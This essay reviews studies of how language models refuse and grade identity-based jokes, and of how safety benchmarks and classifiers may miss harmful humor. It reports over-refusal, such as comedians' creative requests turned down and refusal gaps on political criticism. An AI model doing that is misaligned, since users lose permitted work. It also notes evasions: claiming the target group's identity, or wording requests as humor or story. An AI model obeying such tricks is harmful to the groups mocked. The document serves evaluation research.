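GPT-4o refused jokes about fat people by skinny speakers about 44 points more often than the reverse. Naming a skinny speaker lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 10 points, and naming a fat speaker lowered refusals of jokes about skinny people by about 1 point. With no speaker named, the gap between the two targets must therefore have been larger, at 52.5 points, so the target explains the whole difference.

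For wealthy and poor people, neither speaker effect was significant in any model. With 80 requests per condition, the study could have missed effects of up to about 15 points. Even if it missed an effect of that size in each direction, the joke's target would still explain more than half of Claude's 67.5-point difference.

Across all pairs of different identities, naming the speaker significantly increased refusals in only eight of 440 comparisons, fewer than the roughly eleven expected by chance. One of the eight is probably a real effect. Claude's refusal rate for jokes about bisexual people was 20 points higher when the request named a straight speaker than when it named no speaker.

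Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found that refusal rates differed greatly by target group in requests that named no speaker. They inserted 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay arguing that a nationality should not hold important technology jobs. Among the religions tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Models therefore treat some targets more strictly than others even when the request is not for a joke.

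Models refused less often when the joke was about the speaker's own group. GPT-4o refused jokes about fat people 45 percentage points less often when the speaker was fat than when the request named no speaker. Replacing a White speaker with a Black one lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate for jokes about Black people by 45 points and Grok 4's by about 19. The effect also appeared for privileged groups, with Claude refusing jokes about White people 36 points less often when the speaker was White.

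This allowance is easy to exploit because a chatbot usually cannot check who is asking. Someone who wants jokes mocking fat people could get more of them from GPT-4o by claiming to be fat.

### Judging what the speaker meant

The second test is closer to harm evaluation because the models judged finished jokes. In each prompt, one person told another a joke, and the model had to classify the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain. Kim and colleagues used 400 jokes that mention no social group and 737 disparaging ones from HaHackathon. The first four rows of the table cover the jokes that mention no group.

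| Speaker and listener | Judged malicious | Judged malicious with roles reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied to physically disabled | 46.2% | 21.4% |
| Wealthy to poor | 51.5% | 31.2% |
| White to Black | 39.2% | 25.6% |
| Straight to gay | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| White to Black, joke about Chinese people | 73.1% | 44.3% |

How strictly these models judged a joke depended on who was telling it to whom, even when the joke was about neither person. The last row matters most for detecting harm. If a joke demeans Chinese people whoever tells it, a grader that relied on these judgements would miss 27% of such jokes in one direction and 56% in the other. A developer who saw only the average would not notice the difference. The figures in this row are less certain than the others because the collection has only 29 jokes about Chinese people.

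For jokes that mention no group, the models are more likely to label a harmless joke malicious than to miss a malicious one. Three quarters of these jokes were friendly, self-mocking or cheerful in style, yet the models labeled about half of all these jokes malicious when the speaker was wealthy and the listener was poor.

On average, reversing the roles made 1.7 to 4.0 times as much difference for disparaging jokes about a third group as for jokes that mention no group, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues infer that any mention of identity makes the models more sensitive to the speaker's privilege. That may be right, but the disparaging jokes are also nastier. The pattern did not hold for every pair. For wealthy and poor people, DeepSeek's difference was more than 40% smaller for the disparaging jokes.

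The listener changes along with the speaker, so the test cannot show whether the models judge a joke more harshly because the speaker is White or because the listener is Black. Keeping the listener the same would separate the two. The prompt may also exaggerate the effect, because people rarely mention that "a White person" said something to "a Black person" unless race matters to the story, and a reader could reasonably take the labels as a hint of trouble. Kim and colleagues did not give the same prompts to people, so it is unclear whether the models judge the jokes more harshly than human raters would.

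Nor did the researchers include serious remarks, so the effect may not be specific to jokes.

### Imagined replies to a joke

In the third test, each model played the listener and wrote a reply to the joke. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how warmly they received the joke and, separately, for how much awareness they showed that it might offend. Replies to privileged speakers averaged 3.1 for warmth, compared with 3.7 for replies to marginalized speakers. (Tests two and three used a faster version of Grok 4.)

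Grok had the largest difference in warmth of the five models, at 0.8 points, although Grok 4 had the smallest differences in refusals. A model that writes jokes about almost anyone is therefore not necessarily an even-handed grader.

The setting and the type of joke affected the replies much as they affect people's ratings. When the speaker was privileged, the models were least receptive to a subordinate joking with a boss and most receptive to a friend joking at dinner. They also responded less warmly to jokes about the listener's race than to jokes about the listener's sex. GPT-4o's warmth averaged 2.3 when it played a Black listener hearing a White speaker's jokes about Black people, and 3.9 when it played a woman hearing a man's jokes about women. People in the joke-rating experiments likewise found racist jokes more offensive than sexist ones.

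A difference in these scores is not necessarily a bias. A poor listener may enjoy a rich man's joke less than a rich listener would enjoy a poor man's, and a model that predicts this could be right. Kim and colleagues' abstract describes the awareness score as a rating of social harm, but the score measures how much objection the reply contained.

The scoring also counts some of the model's refusals as the character's replies. In one of the study's examples, the model was asked to play a blind, elderly, Black, Jewish, Mexican woman hearing a pun about a Mexican restaurant chain. It broke character and wrote that it was uncomfortable with the request. GPT-4o scored this response as the woman rejecting the joke, with 1 for warmth and 5 for awareness. If models break character more often when playing marginalized people, part of the measured difference comes from refusals to play the role.

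Human annotators scored 400 of the replies and also rated replies to privileged speakers as less warm. The difference was 0.8 points in their scores and 1.2 in GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's grading overstated the effect by about half.

### Whether the speaker's identity should count

An obvious objection is that a joke's meaning depends on who tells it. *It's Only Funny If We Say It*, by Thai, Borgella and Sanchez, found that people judge jokes this way. In the first study, as described in The Conversation's *Was that joke funny or offensive*, participants saw a mock Facebook profile of a gay or straight man who had posted a joke about gay people. They rated the joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable when the man was gay. In the second study, an Asian, Black or White man posted a joke about Asian people, and participants were most favorable when he was Asian. In the third, participants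 said which groups could acceptably joke about which others. University of Queensland's *It's only funny... if we say it* (2019) reports that people preferred jokes about gender, race and sexual orientation when the teller belonged to the group being joked about.

Thai and colleagues offer two explanations. People may assume that a man joking about his own group means no harm and may even be mocking the stereotype. If so, a clear sign of hostility should override that assumption. Or they may think he has a right to make such jokes whatever his motives, in which case they would make some allowance even for a hostile joke.

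These findings help justify the models' leniency toward people who joke about their own group, but not judging a joke about Chinese people differently depending on whether a White person tells it to a Black person or the other way around, since neither is Chinese. In the second study, Black and White men posted the same joke about Asian people, so comparing the ratings for the two would give a rough human benchmark.

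Even if White speakers were statistically more likely to mean harm, that would be a weak defense of the models, because it would be weak evidence about one person telling one joke, and the joke would repeat the same stereotype about Chinese people whoever told it. As with human raters, asking a grader about the text instead of the speaker should avoid much of the problem.

Kim and colleagues accept that the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom, and they do not want models to treat every speaker identically. They criticise the models for making confident judgements from identity labels alone and hardly ever choosing "uncertain". They think the identities of speaker and listener should make no difference when a joke concerns an unrelated group.

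They propose a stricter rule for requests, under which a model should, in both directions, refuse malicious jokes and write benign ones. This would correct Claude's mistakes with jokes about rich and poor people. But the malicious templates ask for jokes that "mock" or "attack" someone, and satire often does that. A model that followed the rule literally would refuse to mock the wealthy or to write harsh material about being fat for a fat comedian.

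Research on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves, suggests that no single rule about identity would satisfy everyone. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators from the targeted communities said whether they would flag a post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would flag it if the author didn't. The author's assumed identity strongly affected their answers for slurs against women and gay people, but for the slur against Black people, it mattered more whether the post seemed derogatory. The moderation service Perspective gave each post the same score regardless of its author.

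In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested GPT-4o, three other general-purpose models and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. None reliably agreed with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Many of these posts may not be jokes, but the result is a reason to test whether an instruction about speakers changes a grader's labels.

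### Comedians who found chatbots too cautious

Early chatbots already drew complaints for refusing too many jokes. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) studied twenty professional comedians who already used AI in their work. In 2023, they spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then discussed the experience. Several had trouble getting sexual material, dark humor or offensive jokes. One said the chatbot apparently took his dark material as a sign that he was suicidal and stopped helping. Another had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist", which made it harder to write about racism.

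A woman asked a chatbot for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion. Another participant pointed out that the chatbot had written a monologue from a white man's perspective. The comparison is only suggestive because she asked for a monologue about a group, while the other was from one person's point of view. Kim and colleagues' templates avoid that problem, and their results suggest that stating her own identity might have helped her with later models. Naming an Asian speaker lowered refusals of jokes about Asian people by 22 to 36 points in every model except Grok 4.

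The comedians argued that writers discard offensive drafts themselves and that a filter interferes before they can explore an idea. This objection is reasonable for a comedian preparing a show but weaker for someone who plans to post the first draft to harass somebody. The comedians also mostly found the jokes bland, and one compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Mirowski and colleagues did not count refusals, so the study doesn't show how often the chatbots turned down harmless requests.

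### Newer models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that resembles a role reversal. Each of the 1,350 pairs of requests approaches one topic from opposing political sides, and some requests ask for a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, Llama 4 Maverick 9%, and Grok 4 almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also served as the grader, scored itself 94% for even-handedness. Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

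These figures suggest that newer models rarely refuse political requests, but humor was one of nine types of task and had no separate score, so the models could refuse humorous requests more often than the overall rate. If the types were equally common, a model that refused 27% of the humorous requests and no others would refuse only 3% overall. The pairs also concern political positions, so they do not show how the models treat jokes about disabled or poor people.

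The target also affects how models respond to other political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments and leaders. The requests included protest flyers and poems, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit free expression and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

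Here the extra refusals protected powerful people. Kim and colleagues argue that models have learned a social hierarchy and permit jokes aimed at people with more power. If models applied the same rule to political criticism, they would permit criticism of repressive leaders more readily than criticism of most other people. The models may instead have learned separate habits for different subjects, such as caution about disability and caution about breaking a country's laws.

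Neither of these tests attributes the same joke to different speakers. A developer could easily do that with any current grader by having it rate each joke with the roles as written, with the roles reversed, and with no identities given.

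## Jokes in red-team data and safety benchmarks

A developer who doesn't test jokes specifically has to rely on red-teaming and general safety benchmarks. These can reveal that an evaluator underrates the harm in jokes only if they include harmful jokes and somebody checks the evaluator's ratings of those jokes against more trustworthy ratings.

### Red-teaming in 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They prompted the first model with the start of a list of questions to ask someone, and it produced half a million questions. A classifier trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive.

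The chatbot told some jokes even though the prompt did not mention them. When asked about the last thing it had learned that it was proud of, it replied with a pun in which a dyslexic man walks into a bra. The researchers found this joke 546 times in the chatbot's training data.

The classifier flagged 47.6% of the replies containing the words "this joke" as offensive, so it did not excuse everything presented as a joke. But the rest may include harmful jokes that it missed. The researchers also noticed the phrase only because it was among the 100 whose replies the classifier most often flagged. If the classifier had passed nearly every harmful joke, "this joke" would not have been among them.

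A classifier that underrates jokes can also keep them out of a red-team collection. In one of their methods, Perez and colleagues reused earlier questions as examples for writing new ones, and chose each example with a probability proportional to

e^(r/T)

where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. Suppose that a plain insult scores 0.9 and an equally harmful joke scores 0.4. The question that led to the insult is then e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be reused. Another method rewarded the questioning model directly for high scores, and in one version 78% of its questions ended up containing the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. Had joke requests earned low scores, the model would have learned to stop making them.

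Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can miss whole types of failure, and suggest lowering its threshold to catch more. That would help with the final count of offensive replies, but it wouldn't improve the choice of examples, because the formula for choosing them uses the classifier's score, not the threshold.

The researchers came closer to testing jokes when they looked for groups that the chatbot discussed offensively. A model wrote 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group, including one based on the joke about how many people it takes to screw in a lightbulb. In response to many templates, the chatbot made an offensive joke about a group or went along with a hateful premise. The researchers compared results across groups and templates, but they did not compare jokes with other replies.

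Using human red-teamers avoids the problem of a classifier steering the search, but someone still has to score the results. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say offensive or harmful things. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and had each worker rate their own success from 0 to 4, so a worker who thought a sexist joke was harmless fun could rate the attack that produced it as a failure.

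When three other people rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among the four raters was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The reviewers also tagged each conversation by topic. The most common tags included discrimination, hate speech and bullying. These describe the kind of harm, not its form, so a racist joke and a racist rant could get the same tag. The conversations are public, so a researcher could search them for joke requests and have people rescore the replies.

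The workers also supplied training data for a model that scores harmlessness. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Models of this type usually learn scores s such that

P(A is chosen as more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(A) − s(B)))

Training depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. If both replies are jokes, raising both scores by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged, so these comparisons cannot correct a general leniency toward jokes. If one reply is a joke and the other a plain insult, a worker who excuses jokes will choose the insult as more harmful, and the model will learn the same leniency.

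### Applying AILuminate's rules to a joke

AILuminate is a current benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics. It sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a group of language models judges whether each response violates a written standard. A response violates the hate category if it demeans or dehumanizes people because of "sensitive, personal characteristics" (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Barkley's joke about the clock on the stove would seem to violate this category, but the standard allows responses that demean people for their profession or political affiliation, such as a joke about lawyers.

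Ghosh and colleagues' definitions and guidance do not mention jokes, humor or satire, though the full standard is a separate document. Two of the general rules could still lead a grader to pass a harmful joke. One is to assume benign intent when a response is truly ambiguous, and many jokes are ambiguous. The other allows characters in a story to say things that the chatbot could not say in its own voice, as in the paper's example of a scene where one bank robber encourages another.

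Under the second rule, a grader could rate a joke differently from its serious equivalent. Ford's joke about the woman trapped in an elevator could pass as a story about two characters. His serious version is a plain remark about women and laundry, with no characters, so it couldn't pass on those grounds. The rule was presumably meant for fiction and not for jokes, but the published guidance doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. Meta's satire exception at least has a criterion, since it depends on whom the post mocks.

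Version 1.4 of the standard replaces the single judgement with two scores, each from 0 to 2 (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). "Legitimization" measures whether a response treats the hazardous behavior as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it helps someone carry it out. For hate, a 2 on either score is a violation.

It isn't obvious how Barkley's joke would score. For legitimization, a narrative that neither endorses nor condemns the behavior gets a 1, which is not a violation, but a chatbot that supplies a hateful joke on request as if this were routine gets a 2. Graders may be more likely to flag the joke for enablement. Hateful material that is complete and reusable can get a 2 there even if it contains no instructions, and a joke is very easy to reuse. But the example Maple and colleagues give is "distributable hateful rhetoric", and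 a lenient grader might not see a one-liner about a clock that way.

The new standard also requires graders to score the meaning a user could extract from a response, whatever its form. The rule is aimed at disguised responses, such as text in code or cipher, but it also covers content embedded in a narrative. Applied to jokes, the rule would require graders to ignore the humor. Maple and colleagues do not mention jokes in their account of the standard, so graders would have to extend the rule to jokes on their own.

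Human reviewers find these scores hard to assign. When nine people independently labelled 40 responses, their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was a violation, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. The responses came from attempts to defeat models' safety training, and Maple and colleagues do not identify any as jokes. The low agreement on legitimization still suggests that reviewers would have trouble rating jokes, because the verdict on a joke could easily depend on whether it treats prejudice as acceptable.

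MLCommons could add a rule about jokes without rewriting its other rules. It already makes an exception for child sexual exploitation, where a narrative setting doesn't excuse the content. But model graders might not follow a rule about jokes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model graders and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. Chance and Chang found a similar problem with definitions of reclaimed slurs.

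According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 of the benchmark excludes hazards that require a longer context or repeated interactions, "such as bias". It would therefore not measure any cumulative effect of a series of mildly sexist jokes.

### How prompts get into the benchmark

However well a grader handles jokes, a benchmark must include some for it to judge. The companies that wrote AILuminate's prompts had to label each one with details such as its original language and the kind of user it represented. MLCommons encouraged them to label rhetorical style too, but did not require it. Without complete style labels, it is hard to pick out the joke requests and score them separately.

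For the 2026 benchmark, Maple and colleagues chose 264 of these prompts by a procedure that may filter out requests for jokes. They sent the candidates to 12 chatbots and kept a prompt only if the automated evaluator judged at least two of the responses unsafe. An evaluator that often misses harmful jokes would therefore leave fewer joke requests in the benchmark. Suppose three of the chatbots respond to a prompt with a harmful joke. If the evaluator misses 10% of such jokes, the prompt has a 97% chance of being kept, ignoring false alarms. If it misses half, the chance falls to 50%.

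The bias could reverse for prompts that cleared this bar, because the researchers ranked them by how many chatbots had responded safely, and a missed harmful joke counts as a safe response. Two reviewers then picked the final prompts from the top 75 in each category, preferring short, direct prompts with a clear hazardous objective. That preference is sensible for a benchmark, and Röttger and colleagues left humor out of HATECHECK for similar reasons, but it favors plain requests for abuse over requests for jokes that may or may not turn out hateful.

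The evaluator made substantial errors on any kind of text. It missed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled as violations and flagged 37.9% of the rest, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. MLCommons had tuned it to miss as few violations as possible. These figures come from responses to adversarial prompts, which are unusually hard to judge, and one person labelled most of them.

### The same content as a story

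None of this shows that automated evaluators would be lenient toward a joke. The closest evidence is a matched comparison that used stories. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers to harmful requests, half of them labelled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. They then ran four safety classifiers, all language models fine-tuned to judge harm, on every version. A person who relabelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels almost every time, so the rewriting had apparently preserved the harm.

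Bullet points made little difference. In the news style, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate doubled from 12% to 24%, while the other classifiers' rates hardly changed. Stories had the largest effect. The table gives each classifier's figures for the original answers and then for the stories, with d′ and c calculated from the error rates.

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
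| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 1.9 → 1.4 | −0.2 → 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 1.3 → 1.2 | 0.6 → 1.1 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 3.2 → 2.7 | −0.4 → 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 2.9 → 3.0 | −0.3 → −0.6 |

When content was told as a story, three of the four classifiers missed more harmful material and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they became more lenient. On Turkish sarcasm, by contrast, false alarms stayed level or rose. The leniency is clearest in ShieldGemma, which flagged less but distinguished harmful from harmless content almost as well as before. HarmBench and WildGuard also became somewhat worse at telling the two apart. Llama Guard became slightly stricter.

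The samples are small. HarmBench's misses rose from 6 to 18 of 50, too large a change to attribute to chance, but WildGuard's rose only from 1 to 6. False alarms fell by three or four texts per classifier, so the evidence for leniency is weaker than the evidence that misses increased.

Eiras and colleagues did not test a humorous style. Many jokes are very short stories, and a classifier that has learned to rate harmful fiction as safe might rate those jokes as safe too, but one-liners and riddles are less like fiction. The test also used answers to many kinds of harmful requests, whereas most of the evidence on jokes concerns insults to social groups.

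Adding "rewrite this as a joke" to the list of styles would be easy, but the results would be harder to interpret. The method depends on people giving the original and the rewrite the same label. If the person checking the jokes found them less harmful than the originals, the rewriting might have softened the content, or the checker might have been lenient. In the second case, the test would leave out misses it was supposed to count. Someone would have to compare each joke with its original and judge whether the insult was still there, instead of rating how harmful the joke seemed.

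MLCommons considered ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard's predecessor, among other models, for AILuminate's first evaluator. It keeps the final selection secret so that developers cannot get a perfect score by filtering their chatbots' responses with the same models. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the story test on the actual evaluator, although MLCommons could.

Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Using Humor to Bypass Safety Guardrails in Large Language Models*, found that humorous wording in unsafe requests can make models more likely to comply. Whether a model complies is separate from how its response is rated, and a grader could still rate the response correctly.

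### A gap that disappears in the average

Benchmark scores combine many kinds of content. Maple and colleagues report that 11% of responses to ordinary prompts were unsafe overall, but the rate was 1.6% for violent crimes and 20.3% for sexual content. They publish a figure for each hazard but none for jokes, so readers can't compare jokes with other content.

AILuminate's official English test has 12,000 prompts, of which 1,000 concern hate. Suppose that 50 of those 1,000 ask for jokes. A chatbot responds to 40% of the joke requests with a harmful joke and gives a harmful response to 2% of all other prompts. Two graders judge everything else perfectly, but one catches every harmful joke and the other misses half. They would report these rates of harmful responses:

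| Prompts | Grader that catches every harmful joke | Grader that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| The 1,000 about hate | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| The 50 that ask for jokes | 40% | 20% |

The error in the overall rate is the error on jokes multiplied by jokes' share of the prompts. Here that is 20 percentage points times 50/12,000, or less than a tenth of a point. The hate score is off by one point, but a developer who saw 2.9% would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

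AILuminate's grades could hide missed harmful jokes even if jokes were common. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that version 1.0 grades a chatbot by comparing its number of violations with those of reference models. If the evaluator misses half of the harmful jokes from every model, the reference models' counts fall too. Maple and colleagues regard this as an advantage of relative grading, because it offsets some of the error that all systems share. This helps in ranking chatbots, but it also lets a chatbot keep a good grade when the evaluator misses harmful jokes from both the chatbot and the reference models.

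A developer could instead use a collection of jokes, such as Sharshar and colleagues' benchmark, though some humor collections are unsuitable. In their comparison, r/Jokes and several others have no harm labels, while Hateful Memes, Memotion and D-HUMOR have harm labels but consist of memes.

If the joke requests in a general benchmark were labelled, somebody could also check the grader's verdicts on the 50 responses in the example by hand. Only 20 of those responses would be harmful, so a grader that missed 10 could have a true miss rate anywhere between about 30% and 70%. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 harmful jokes, which would require 250 joke requests to this chatbot.
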